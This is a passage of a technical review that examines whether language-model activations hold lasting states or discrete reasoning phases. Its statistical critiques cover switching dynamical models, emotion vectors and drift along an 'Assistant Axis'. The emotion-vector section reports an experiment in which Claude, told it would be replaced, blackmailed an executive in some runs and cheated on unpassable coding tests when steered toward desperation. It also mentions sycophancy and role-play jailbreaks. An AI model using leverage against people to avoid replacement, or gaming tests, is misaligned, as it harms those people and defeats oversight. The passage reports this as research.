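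Of these methods, only Temporal SAEs give token-level durations without averaging over earlier tokens. To find out how much the training contributes to those durations, a researcher could train several copies with different weights on the contrastive loss, starting from zero. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison with the Matryoshka SAE is close to running this experiment with two weights. If a feature for the same concept lasted about 60 tokens at every weight, the loss probably didn't create that duration. If it lasted 5 tokens without the loss and 60 with it, the researcher would need other evidence before attributing the longer duration to the model.

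Matching features between copies is difficult because each copy learns its own dictionary. It is easier to keep one trained SAE and change the text. Luo and colleagues' stitched documents, in which every sentence comes from a different source, would work well for this. Features that follow the subject of a document should stay active for much less time in stitched text than in natural text. If a feature stays active equally long in both, it is responding to something other than the subject.

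These checks matter most when the features feed into a further analysis. If an analyst fits a sticky hidden Markov model to a Temporal SAE's high-level features, both the contrastive loss and the model's stickiness parameter κ favor persistence. Setting κ to zero would remove only κ's contribution. The same problem arises when researchers use a contrastive loss to represent whole reasoning steps and then look for states among them.

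## Switching models of language-model reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These traces seem to have phases, such as restating the problem, calculating, expressing doubt about a result, checking it and concluding. Several groups have asked whether the model's activations go through phases too, and most have looked for them with statistical models that can only describe the activations as a series of states.

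The simplest approach labels the steps, then counts transitions between labels. In *PRISM* (2026), a language model sorts each step into categories such as "analysis and computation" or "uncertainty and verification", and a Markov chain estimates which category is likely to come next. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups the steps into clusters and also models the transitions with a Markov chain. Set-up clusters tend to appear early and synthesis clusters late, which the paper takes as evidence of meaningful phases. But a quantity that drifted steadily from the first step to the last would produce the same order, because clustering would divide it into early, middle and late groups. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) adds that such clusters have no intrinsic dynamical meaning, since the transition graph changes with the layer, step length, clustering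 algorithm and training checkpoint.

A switching linear dynamical system asks more of its states, because each one has to predict how the activation will move next.

### Four regimes from the errors of a linear fit

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded final-layer activations at the end of each sentence from eight models answering benchmark questions. A single linear rule predicting each activation from the previous one explained 51% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.51$), and its errors formed several clusters. They interpreted the clusters as separate regimes, with activations staying in one regime until noise pushes them into another. Information criteria suggested four regimes.

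They then fitted a switching model with four regimes:

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+V\big(M_{s}V^\top h_t+b_{s}\big)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation after sentence $t$, and $V$ contains 40 principal components, which capture about half of the variance. Each regime $s$ has its own matrix $M_s$, offset $b_s$ and noise.

The clusters that motivated the regimes are weak evidence for them. The clustering ignored sentence order, so it can't show that regimes last from one sentence to the next. Several clusters of errors could also result from pooling eight models and several benchmarks, or from fitting a straight line to curved dynamics.

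The switching model predicted held-out data better than a model with one regime in the same 40 dimensions, with an $R^2$ of 0.74 compared with 0.58. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.68 for the switching model.) A model with four regimes that each added only a constant shift, regardless of the current activation, scored 0.35. So the current activation predicts the next one better than the regime does, although using both works best.

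Some of the gain may come from how the regimes were inferred. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities using only the activations so far, but compute them with forward–backward inference, which normally uses later activations as well. If it did here, the regime for a step already depended on the activation the model was supposed to predict. This can greatly inflate $R^2$. If an analyst labels independent Gaussian noise "high" or "low" after seeing it, then "predicts" each value using its group's average, the $R^2$ is 0.64, although the noise is unpredictable.

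The data are also poorly suited to measuring persistence. About 9,800 traces yielded about 40,000 transitions, or roughly four each, so most traces were too short to contain a long episode. The researchers discarded transitions in which the activation moved very little, which are the steps where a system at rest would be easiest to see.

In a second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misleading prompts into longer chains of about 50 sentences and asked the language model at each step whether it accepted a false claim. The belief score, a probability between 0 and 1, tended to stay near one end or jump to the other. A three-regime model predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would end up accepting the claim, compared with 68% for a recurrent neural network. It also predicted the activations better. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for switching, because a recurrent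 network can represent continuous nonlinear dynamics. However, the paper's text and table give different scores for the recurrent network's predictions of the activations (about 0.57 and 0.48), and the concern about using later activations applies here too.

The belief scores don't establish two discrete beliefs, since a probability scale compresses differences at its high and low ends. Many jumps also came immediately after a misleading prompt, so the text had changed abruptly too. The researchers sometimes saw delayed jumps, which are more interesting because no new prompt explains their timing.

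### Comparing base and reasoning-tuned models

Harrasse and colleagues asked whether training a model to reason makes its states last longer. They compared three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They also compared Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The questions came from GSM8K and SVAMP (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (an exam covering many subjects).

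The analysis takes the activation at the last token of each sentence. An encoder called CEBRA, which neuroscientists developed for brain recordings, then compresses it into a shorter list of numbers. Training moves the encodings of adjacent sentences closer together and separates those of sentences that are far apart in a trace or come from different problems. Expectation–maximisation then fits a switching model to the compressed trace, again with one linear rule for each state. The method therefore has two persistence priors, one in the encoder's training and one in the switching model's transition matrix.

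The table gives averages over the four datasets, with the number of states chosen by BIC. "Effective states" counts how many states a model uses, giving less weight to rare ones. The arrows run from the base model to the reasoning model.

| Model pair | Chance of staying | Effective states | Distance from random switching | Chance of staying minus 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
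| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen/QwQ-32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Persistence rose clearly in Llama and somewhat in the 32B pair, but hardly changed in the other two. The paper's title, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, is therefore stronger than its main results. Harrasse and colleagues themselves describe a broader reorganisation rather than a uniform increase in persistence.

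They put most weight on the fourth column, which rose in all four pairs and which they interpret as more differentiated transitions between states. It measures how far each row of the transition matrix is from choosing the next state uniformly at random:

$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big|T_{ij}-\frac1K\Big|$$

If the chance of staying is the only entry in the row above $1/K$, this sum equals that chance minus $1/K$, however the other transitions are arranged. The last column gives this difference, calculated from the averages in the table, and is within 0.02 of every reported value. The fourth column therefore adds almost no information to the two before it. It rises because the models stay longer or use more states, and it contains little information about which state follows which.

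### What the controls rule out

The first control addresses accuracy. Reasoning models solve more problems, so their states might last longer only because correct solutions differ from incorrect ones. Harrasse and colleagues repeated the analysis on GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved, fixing the number of states at five. Mean segment length still rose from 2.18 to 4.73 sentences in Qwen-1.5B (1,065 problems) and from 2.86 to 8.65 in Qwen-14B (1,116 problems), so correctness alone can't explain the difference.

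Longer traces might explain why reasoning models have longer segments. Reasoning models usually write much longer answers, and a segment can't be longer than its trace. If a reasoning model also splits the same calculation into more sentences, its segments will contain more sentences even if the underlying phases haven't changed. Comparing traces with the same number of sentences, and measuring segments in tokens as well, would help to separate these effects.

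A second control shuffled the sentences within each trace before fitting the switching model. The table shows the mean segment length in sentences, first for the true order and then for the shuffled order.

| Model and dataset | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 2.16 → 1.32 | 6.12 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 3.20 → 1.96 | 7.98 → 3.04 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 6.48 → 4.55 | 7.82 → 3.05 |
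| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.42 → 2.12 | 6.05 → 2.59 |
| Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 2.82 → 1.87 | 3.45 → 1.84 |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 3.91 → 3.71 | 6.79 → 2.14 |

In reasoning models, shuffling sentences removed about half to two thirds of the segment length, which is good evidence that the order of their sentences matters. In base Llama-8B, 70% of the length remained on GSM8K and 95% on MATH-500, so most of its apparent persistence doesn't depend on order.

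Five equally common states in random order would produce runs of only 1.25 sentences. If state $k$ covers a share $\pi_k$ of the sentences, the mean run in random order is

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_k\pi_k^2}$$

A mean of 4.55 could arise if one state covered about 88% of all sentences. It could also arise if the states distinguished whole traces, for example by topic, because shuffling sentences within a trace leaves its topic unchanged. In either case, a long segment wouldn't mean that the model had entered a phase of reasoning and later left it.

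Part of the difference between base and reasoning models also remained after shuffling. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, reasoning segments were 5.79 sentences longer than base segments in the true order and 3.84 sentences longer when shuffled.

Shuffling also made the switching model predict worse than a single linear rule in every setting. As with any shuffle, this shows correlation over time, not plateaus. In the true order, switching added only 0.035 to 0.116 to $R^2$, and the base model gained more than the reasoning model in all six settings in the table above. If reasoning training created distinct regimes, one might expect switching to help more after that training.

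In the third control, Harrasse and colleagues retrained the encoder to give similar representations to randomly chosen, non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. With five states, reasoning models were still more likely than base models to stay in the same state in all 12 settings, though in one setting the probabilities were nearly equal (0.66 and 0.65). Averaged over the settings, the probability of staying fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for base models and from 0.81 to 0.79 for reasoning models. Rewarding similarity between adjacent sentences therefore isn't necessary for the difference.

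But the replacement also has a persistence prior. Pairing random sentences from one trace favors features that stay the same throughout the trace, such as the subject of the problem, because the sentences share them.

A better control replaces CEBRA with principal components, which involve no contrastive training. When Harrasse and colleagues did this, they again found a difference between base and reasoning models, but the states were much less persistent and the segments much shorter. They call this over-fragmentation, which assumes that the longer segments are correct. Predictive scores can't show which encoder is right, because each encoder is scored on how well its own output can be predicted, and CEBRA's training makes successive outputs similar and so easier to predict. So the difference between models may hold with either encoder, but the number of sentences a state lasts depends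 on the encoder.

The last control varied the prior strength κ from 0 to 5. The effective number of states changed by at most 0.10, and the distance from random switching changed by at most 0.0093. The results don't include the chance of staying in the same state, but it probably changed little too, because the distance from random switching closely follows it.

These values of κ are too small relative to the data to test much. If 1,600 of 2,000 transitions out of one of the five states are self-transitions, adding five to the self-transition count raises the estimated probability of staying only from 0.8000 to 0.8005. The paper's update formula, however, adds κ to the count for every transition, not just self-transitions. With κ at 5, the estimate would then fall to 0.793, so a prior meant to increase persistence would very slightly reduce it.

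Setting κ to zero also leaves the learned transition matrix unchanged, and it still assigns a high probability to staying in any state where the fit found long segments. Fixing every transition probability at one fifth during the fit would remove this bias toward staying, but not the encoder's.

### Swapping the rules between states

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether it matters which state's rule predicts which step. They kept the fitted rules but randomly reassigned them to the states. Predictions became much worse for every model and dataset, especially in later layers. The researchers concluded that the states are distinct dynamical modes rather than arbitrary labels.

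An arbitrary division of a smooth system can pass the same test. Consider a number that follows one equation forever:

$$z_{t+1}=1-2z_t^2$$

The series moves irregularly between −1 and 1 and has no hidden state. The best single straight line for predicting each value from the previous one explains none of the variance, because the curve rises on one side of zero and falls equally on the other. Two lines, one fitted to negative values (state A) and one to positive values (state B), together explain 95% of the variance. Swapping the lines gives an $R^2$ of about −19. The labelled states don't persist, because the sign stays the same at only half of the steps.

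*Recurrent switching linear dynamical systems* (2016) fitted a switching model to the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system that circles one centre for a while and then another. The model assigned a separate state to the motion around each centre, although the same three smooth equations govern all of it. *Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling* (2018) divided the same system into two pieces and then four, and predictions were better with four.

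The swap shows that one linear rule isn't enough and that the fitted rules differ, but not that the states are distinct. Harrasse and colleagues found that prediction improves with a few states and then levels off, but this doesn't establish distinct states either, since a few straight pieces can approximate most of a gentle curve. A larger effect in later layers could mean more distinct states or just more strongly curved dynamics.

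They also checked whether the labelled sequences behave like a first-order Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Most sequences from reasoning models did. But the fitting algorithm assigned the labels under this same assumption, so the result shows only that the assumption didn't fail badly.

The states correspond to recognisable features of the text. A language model labelled each sentence with a stage of reasoning, and in the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model one state contained 78% of the sentences labelled as uncertainty and 68% of those labelled as self-checking. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what share of all sentences that state contained. Even a strong match between states and stages would not show whether the stages have sharp boundaries inside the model.

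### Persistence with too many states

Harrasse and colleagues prove that the problem of cloned states also affects switching models, and they calculate how much persistence it hides. Suppose the true system spends a share $\pi_r$ of its time in state $r$ and stays there with probability $T_{rr}$, but the fitted model splits $r$ into copies. If $\bar\delta$ is the average chance of remaining in the same copy when the system stays in $r$, the overall chance of staying falls by

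$$\pi_rT_{rr}(1-\bar\delta)$$

With $\pi_r=0.4$, $T_{rr}=0.8$ and two copies chosen at random, apparent persistence falls by 0.16, so a system with a true persistence of 0.80 would appear to have 0.64. The likelihood could not reveal this error with any amount of data, because persistence isn't identified once the model has more states than the system.

This result undermines some of the paper's controls, several of which fix the number of states at five. BIC usually selected fewer than five for the base Qwen models and more for the reasoning versions. The following table shows the chance of staying in the same state in the four settings where the BIC-selected switching models gave the base model higher persistence than the reasoning version.

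| Setting | Effective states under BIC | Chance of staying under BIC | Chance of staying with five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 0.88 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.76 |
| Qwen-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 2.0 → 7.0 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |
| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 3.6 → 6.6 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Qwen-14B, SVAMP | 2.4 → 7.4 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.84 |

In all four, fixing the number of states reverses the comparison. The reasoning models change little or become more persistent, while the base models become much less persistent. This is expected if five states were too many for the base models and the extra states were near copies. The two analyses may also differ in layer and in how they average the chance of staying, so cloning may not explain the whole reversal.

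Choosing the number of states by BIC doesn't make the comparison fair either. Longer traces contain more sentences, and BIC can select more states for a larger sample when the switching model is only an approximation. Simulations by Pohle and colleagues showed that BIC often selects extra states to compensate for correlation or durations that the model doesn't describe. The larger number of states found in reasoning models could therefore partly reflect how much they write.

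The most direct way to test whether training causes persistence is to follow one model through training. Harrasse and colleagues did this with Llama-8B, using 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. The effective number of states rose from 2 to 9 on MATH-500 within the first quarter of training, but the chance of staying in the same state fell over the course of training. They suggest that longer or fuller training might be needed to restore it.

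They also offer a theoretical reason for persistence. Reinforcement learning rewards whole solutions, so it may favour continuing with a coherent strategy over switching. Their proof assumes that continuing usually has the higher expected reward, which is the claim that needs evidence. Three of the four reasoning models in the study learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so any effect of reinforcement learning on them would have to come through those traces.

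### Transplanting dynamics and pruning traces

To test whether the states control anything, Harrasse and colleagues used the switching model fitted to a reasoning model to steer its base model. Every 20 tokens, their procedure assigns the base model's activation to the nearest state and looks up the most likely next state in the reasoning model's transition matrix. It then adds a vector that pushes the activation in the direction the fitted rules predict for that state.

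They applied this to problems that the base model had failed eight times out of eight, and again sampled eight answers to each.

| Model | Dataset | Problems | Share solved with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 60% |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 24% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 22% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 46% |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 33% |
| Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 28% |

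The baseline is zero only because the researchers selected problems on which the model had already failed. The model would solve some of them on a second attempt without any steering. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and eight new attempts then have a 34% chance of including a correct answer. At a success rate of 10%, the chance of a correct answer in the new attempts is 57%. Such chance successes could account for most of the results in the table, and the researchers needed a new set of unsteered answers to measure how often they occur.

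The vector may also have little to do with switching. If a state is more likely than not to continue, the most likely next state is the current one, so the procedure usually pushes the model to stay in its current state. It also rescales every push to a size that doesn't depend on how large a change the fitted rules predict. Testing a random vector of the same size, and one pointing towards the reasoning model's average activation, would show whether the states matter. As it stands, the experiment provides weak evidence of control and no evidence of plateaus.

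A second application, PrefixGuard, chooses among solutions and leaves the activations unchanged. It starts four solutions to a problem, stops them after a quarter of the token budget, and keeps the one with the best score. The score combines several measures from the encoder and the switching model, including a penalty for time spent in states previously associated with wrong answers. PrefixGuard then finishes that solution, generates some new ones, and selects a final answer.

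PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points. The largest was 12.5 points, for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, where the baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 21.7 points across runs. The same model's accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro.

These gains suggest that early activations help predict whether a solution will succeed. They are not evidence of persistence, because the penalty depends only on the share of sentences in bad states, regardless of their order. PrefixGuard also learns from earlier correct and incorrect answers, which self-consistency doesn't use. A simple probe trained on the same answers would be a fairer comparison, and if it did equally well, the discrete states would be unnecessary.

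### Rival accounts without discrete phases

*Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, by Gupta and Kumar, is the closest thing to a replication, and it reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted switching linear dynamical systems to 997 mathematical traces from the DeepSeek version of Llama-8B, one of the models that Harrasse and colleagues studied. The inferred states had almost no relation to the phases of reasoning, with agreement of at most 0.005 across all settings on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The states instead corresponded to position in the trace and token type.

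This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that switching models will find phases of reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning is continuous. Gupta and Kumar found that the directions in which activations vary most are unrelated to the directions that distinguish phases, so standard dimensionality reduction discards the phase signal. Without that signal, a switching model can't recover discrete phases even if they exist. Activations did change at phase boundaries, but only slightly. The change on one principal component was 0.29 standard deviations, so the best single cutoff would correctly identify which side of a boundary an activation came from only about 56% of the time.

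The two studies used different layers, and the difference in dimensionality reduction may matter even more. Harrasse and colleagues also chose layers where persistence and the other measures were stable and favourable, so their figures may not be typical of the whole model.

Continuous models can produce clean phases too. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used one network to compress all the activations up to a token into 128 numbers and trained a second to predict the next 128 from the current ones. Neither network contains discrete states. They then clustered the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it solved mathematics problems. In one trace, the clusters followed a long calculation repeatedly interrupted by doubt, then checking and a final answer. Clusters of raw activations, principal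 components and features from ordinary or temporal sparse autoencoders switched much more often.

The steadiness again comes partly from the training. The objective favours summaries that change slowly, because they are easier to predict than ones that change at every token, and the encoder can combine information from the entire preceding text. Unsurprisingly, then, these summaries predicted their own next values better than the alternatives did. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used them to predict sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) early in an answer and to steer how a model solved problems. Useful prediction and control therefore don't require a model with discrete states.

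*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) treats a chain of thought as a smooth curve through the space of representations, with each step as a point along it. It presents smoothness as a working hypothesis. The points alone cannot refute this hypothesis, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite series of points, including one that jumps between two levels. Fitting a recurrent network and a switching model to the same activations, without contrastive training, and scoring both on whole held-out traces would give better evidence about whether the smooth or the switching description is right.

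## Whether the model holds a state or rereads the text

Smooth and switching models of reasoning both predict each activation from the ones just before it. A language model isn't limited in that way, because it computes every token's activation with access to all the earlier text. If a probe's score stays high for 300 tokens, there are three possible explanations, and more than one can be true:

1. *Steady text*: the words keep expressing the property, and the activations follow the words.
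2. *Stored information*: the property appeared earlier, and the model retrieves it from activations it has saved.
3. *A controlling state*: the signal affects what the model writes next.

### What attention makes available

The part of each layer that reads earlier tokens is called *attention*. From each token's activation, the layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then compares the current query with all the keys so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

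$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}w_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad w_{tj}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. Token 400 can therefore read token 5 directly, without the tokens in between passing the information along. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the software saves the keys and values in a *KV cache*, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

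The cache is formally a state, since the cache and the next token together determine the model's predictions. But *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that processing the full text from the beginning gives an identical result. Two copies of a model that have processed the same text are therefore in the same state, apart from rounding, whereas two mice with the same recorded history could still differ internally. A language model can't have a mood that is independent of its text, so the useful question is where the cache stores information and how later tokens use it.

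Information in these models also moves in only one direction through the layers. Attention in layer 20 reads the output of layer 19, so layer 20's output at one token has no direct effect on layer 20's output at the next. It can influence higher layers at later tokens, but it can affect lower layers only by changing which token the model writes. A layer therefore can't sustain its own activity the way the neurons in the hypothalamus appeared to. When a probe at one layer gives a steady reading, the layers below have produced the signal again at every token.

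This limits how far information can travel in short steps. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, show that if each layer can read back $W-1$ tokens, $L$ layers can reach back at most $L(W-1)$. A relay that passed information from each token to its neighbour would use up one layer per token. In a 36-layer model it would end after 36 tokens, so anything that lasts for 400 must travel in longer jumps or through the text. (Some newer models also have recurrent layers, which do pass a state from token to token, and this argument doesn't cover them.)

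### Why late decoding doesn't show maintenance

Suppose a user mentions that her dog has died and asks for help cancelling its insurance. At token 300 of the reply, a probe detects sadness. The model may have just offered condolences, or attention may have retrieved the user's message because the model was about to offer them. Either way, the reading at token 300 doesn't show that the signal was present at token 200.

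A probe for sadness that finds nothing at token 200 doesn't show that the model has lost the information. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) argues that a single activation mostly keeps what is useful for predicting the next token, while the model can still access every earlier position through the cache. Sadness could be absent from the current activation and return a hundred tokens later.

Steady text is common enough to be the default explanation when a model seems to hold a state. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had language models debate copies of themselves for up to 20 turns and measured only the text of the replies. Each model's replies moved towards a characteristic region, and the distance to the nearest other model's replies was greater than the spread within that region. A probe on these models' activations could easily show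 what looks like a lasting state, but it might only be detecting their writing style.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence on a property people expect to persist comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token on. An emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for half the variance in neutral conversations, which reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation.

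Averaging over a story favours directions that stay active throughout it, but the vectors still responded most strongly to the parts of the stories that expressed or implied the emotion. The averaging therefore didn't create this local pattern and, if anything, made it weaker.

Other tests also suggested that the vectors mainly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. In eight conversations where the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The readings just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. When a text described two people with different emotions, the vector for each person's emotion became active again when the text referred back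 to that person.

In one experiment, a user says that things in her marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the "happy" vector differed between the two versions during the shared description, so the words being read can't explain the whole signal. The difference was small for most of the description and became large again just before the reply. That pattern looks more like retrieval when the information is needed than like a mood held at a constant level. The experiment doesn't show whether the model retrieved the information from the word "hard" or "good" itself or from tokens after it.

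Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a preamble gave a character an emotion that the character then expressed, hid or had no occasion to mention. A probe trained to distinguish 15 emotions was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents the probe responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The preamble was also still in the context, so the model could have retrieved the emotion from there through attention.

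They suggest that consistent emotional behaviour across a conversation may come from reactivating similar concepts at each step, perhaps by retrieving them through attention. They don't rule out a persistent state that their probes missed, which could be encoded nonlinearly or exist only in the keys and values.

The vectors do affect behaviour. In one test, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' typical size raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly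 suppressed to 70% with it strongly added. In one of these tasks, the steered model cheated even though its text showed no sign of desperation.

Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to agree with users inappropriately, and steering it away from them made it harsher. This is strong evidence that the vectors control Claude's behaviour, but as with the Temporal SAE features, continuous steering can't show how long a signal would normally last. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the vectors change the output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as biological emotions do.

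In another of their experiments, Claude had to choose between two activities, and the researchers steered only the tokens that described one group of activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' preference ratings by an average of 212 Elo points (the scale used to rank chess players), and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Claude made its choice a few tokens later, after the steering had stopped. The text was the same with and without steering, so the changed activations must have influenced the choice through the cache.

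### Decoding a user's emotion late in a reply

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) tested persistence over a longer distance. They gave emotional messages to Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B and generated replies of up to 512 tokens. A probe then used an activation from the reply to predict whether the user's message was neutral or expressed one of six emotions.

Zhang and Zhong also gave the probe the token's position in the reply, as a learned vector. They trained the probe at random positions and tested it from the start of the reply to token 400. Anger and fear remained decodable longest. Joy and surprise faded much sooner, and disgust faded much faster than anger. Zhang and Zhong present the decay as smoothed accuracy curves and don't estimate a half-life for each emotion.

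Because the probe has access to the position, it can use different evidence at different points. It might rely on an apology near the start and on practical advice at token 300. High accuracy at both positions wouldn't mean that the same signal had lasted. Training a probe at one position and testing it at another would show whether the model represents the emotion the same way throughout.

The curves also average over replies, so a gradual decline could come from abrupt losses at different tokens in different replies, as with stepping neurons. Short replies end before the later tokens, so the later part of the curve describes only conversations that led to long replies.

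A consistent tone in the text could explain much of the persistence. Zhang and Zhong suggest that anger and fear last because the assistant maintains a calming or sympathetic tone. In a separate experiment, they had another language model label the emotion that each reply expressed. In their figures, averaged equally across the seven categories, the reply's emotion matched the user's 44% of the time for Qwen and 38% for LLaMA, compared with 14% expected by chance.

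Those percentages underestimate how much the reply reveals about the user's emotion. Only 18% of angry messages to Qwen received a reply labelled angry, but a calm apology can also be a good clue that the user was angry. The right baseline is a classifier trained to guess the user's emotion from the reply's words alone. Without one, the experiment shows that the emotion can be decoded from the activations hundreds of tokens later, but gives only weak evidence that the model maintained it.

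### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Language models can also drift from their usual character in long conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this drift in three open models. They generated responses in which each model played 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations over each response. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's default behaviour minus the average for the roles. A low value along this axis means the model is less like its usual assistant character.

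They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four settings. The models stayed near their usual values when helping with code or writing, but drifted from them in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The same pattern appeared with three models playing the user.

The plotted drift is an average over the tokens in each turn and then over conversations, so it could hide a single jump in each conversation. Like turn-averaged features, it also can't show whether every token in a turn shifted slightly or one theatrical paragraph shifted a lot.

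The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in its change from the previous turn. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position, though they note that the message depends on the conversation.

These figures are consistent with a model that has no memory of its previous position. Suppose the message alone determines a share $R^2$ of the variance in position, the rest is independent noise, and the contributions of successive messages have correlation $c$. The message then explains this share of the variance in the change:

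$$\frac{R^2(1-c)^2}{2R^2(1-c)+2(1-R^2)}$$

With $R^2=0.65$ and $c=0.55$, the result is 0.10. A gradual drift could therefore arise because users' messages become more emotional or philosophical and the model simply responds to each one.

Earlier turns do matter for behaviour. The researchers began conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the role instruction was still in the context, so the model could have reread it when the harmful request came.

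Interventions show that the axis affects behaviour. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted value, *activation capping* changes an activation $h$ to

$$h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

This raises values below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the others unchanged. Applied at several layers, it reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability. Like continuous steering, this is evidence of control but little evidence of persistence.

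### Signals that rise before a switch

Activations can also contain information about text the model hasn't written yet. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five small models to list as many animals as they could. The models tended to name several related animals, such as sea creatures, before switching to another category.

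The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to write. Category words such as "water" became more active before the model switched to that category, even though the model wasn't writing them. Their activity peaked at the switch and then declined. Words for other categories also became more active before the switch, but their activity dropped sharply at the switch.

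The signal rose early, so it doesn't just reflect the latest animal. The model could still be calculating it afresh from the list so far, which is in the text. A switch became more likely as the lens showed fewer unused animals from the current category among its 25 strongest words. A model that recalculated this supply of unused animals after each new one would produce a gradual signal before an abrupt change in the text.

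The shape of the signal is also poor evidence of plateaus. The lists have clear segments, but on average the signal for the category word rose and fell within them instead of staying level. But the groups vary in length (averaging only 2.4 animals in one model), so the average after a switch includes both groups that have ended and groups that are continuing. Individual lists would show whether the signal fades within a group.

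Leckie and colleagues also found a general direction that predicted switching in categories it wasn't trained on. In Gemma 2 9B, it distinguished the moment before a switch from other moments with an AUROC of 0.72, and activity along it increased as a group went on. Adding the direction raised the share of animals that began a new group from 29% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 7%. Random directions of the same size didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that the direction controls switching, but a gradually changing tendency to switch would explain the results as well as two discrete modes would.

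### Keeping the text and changing the cache

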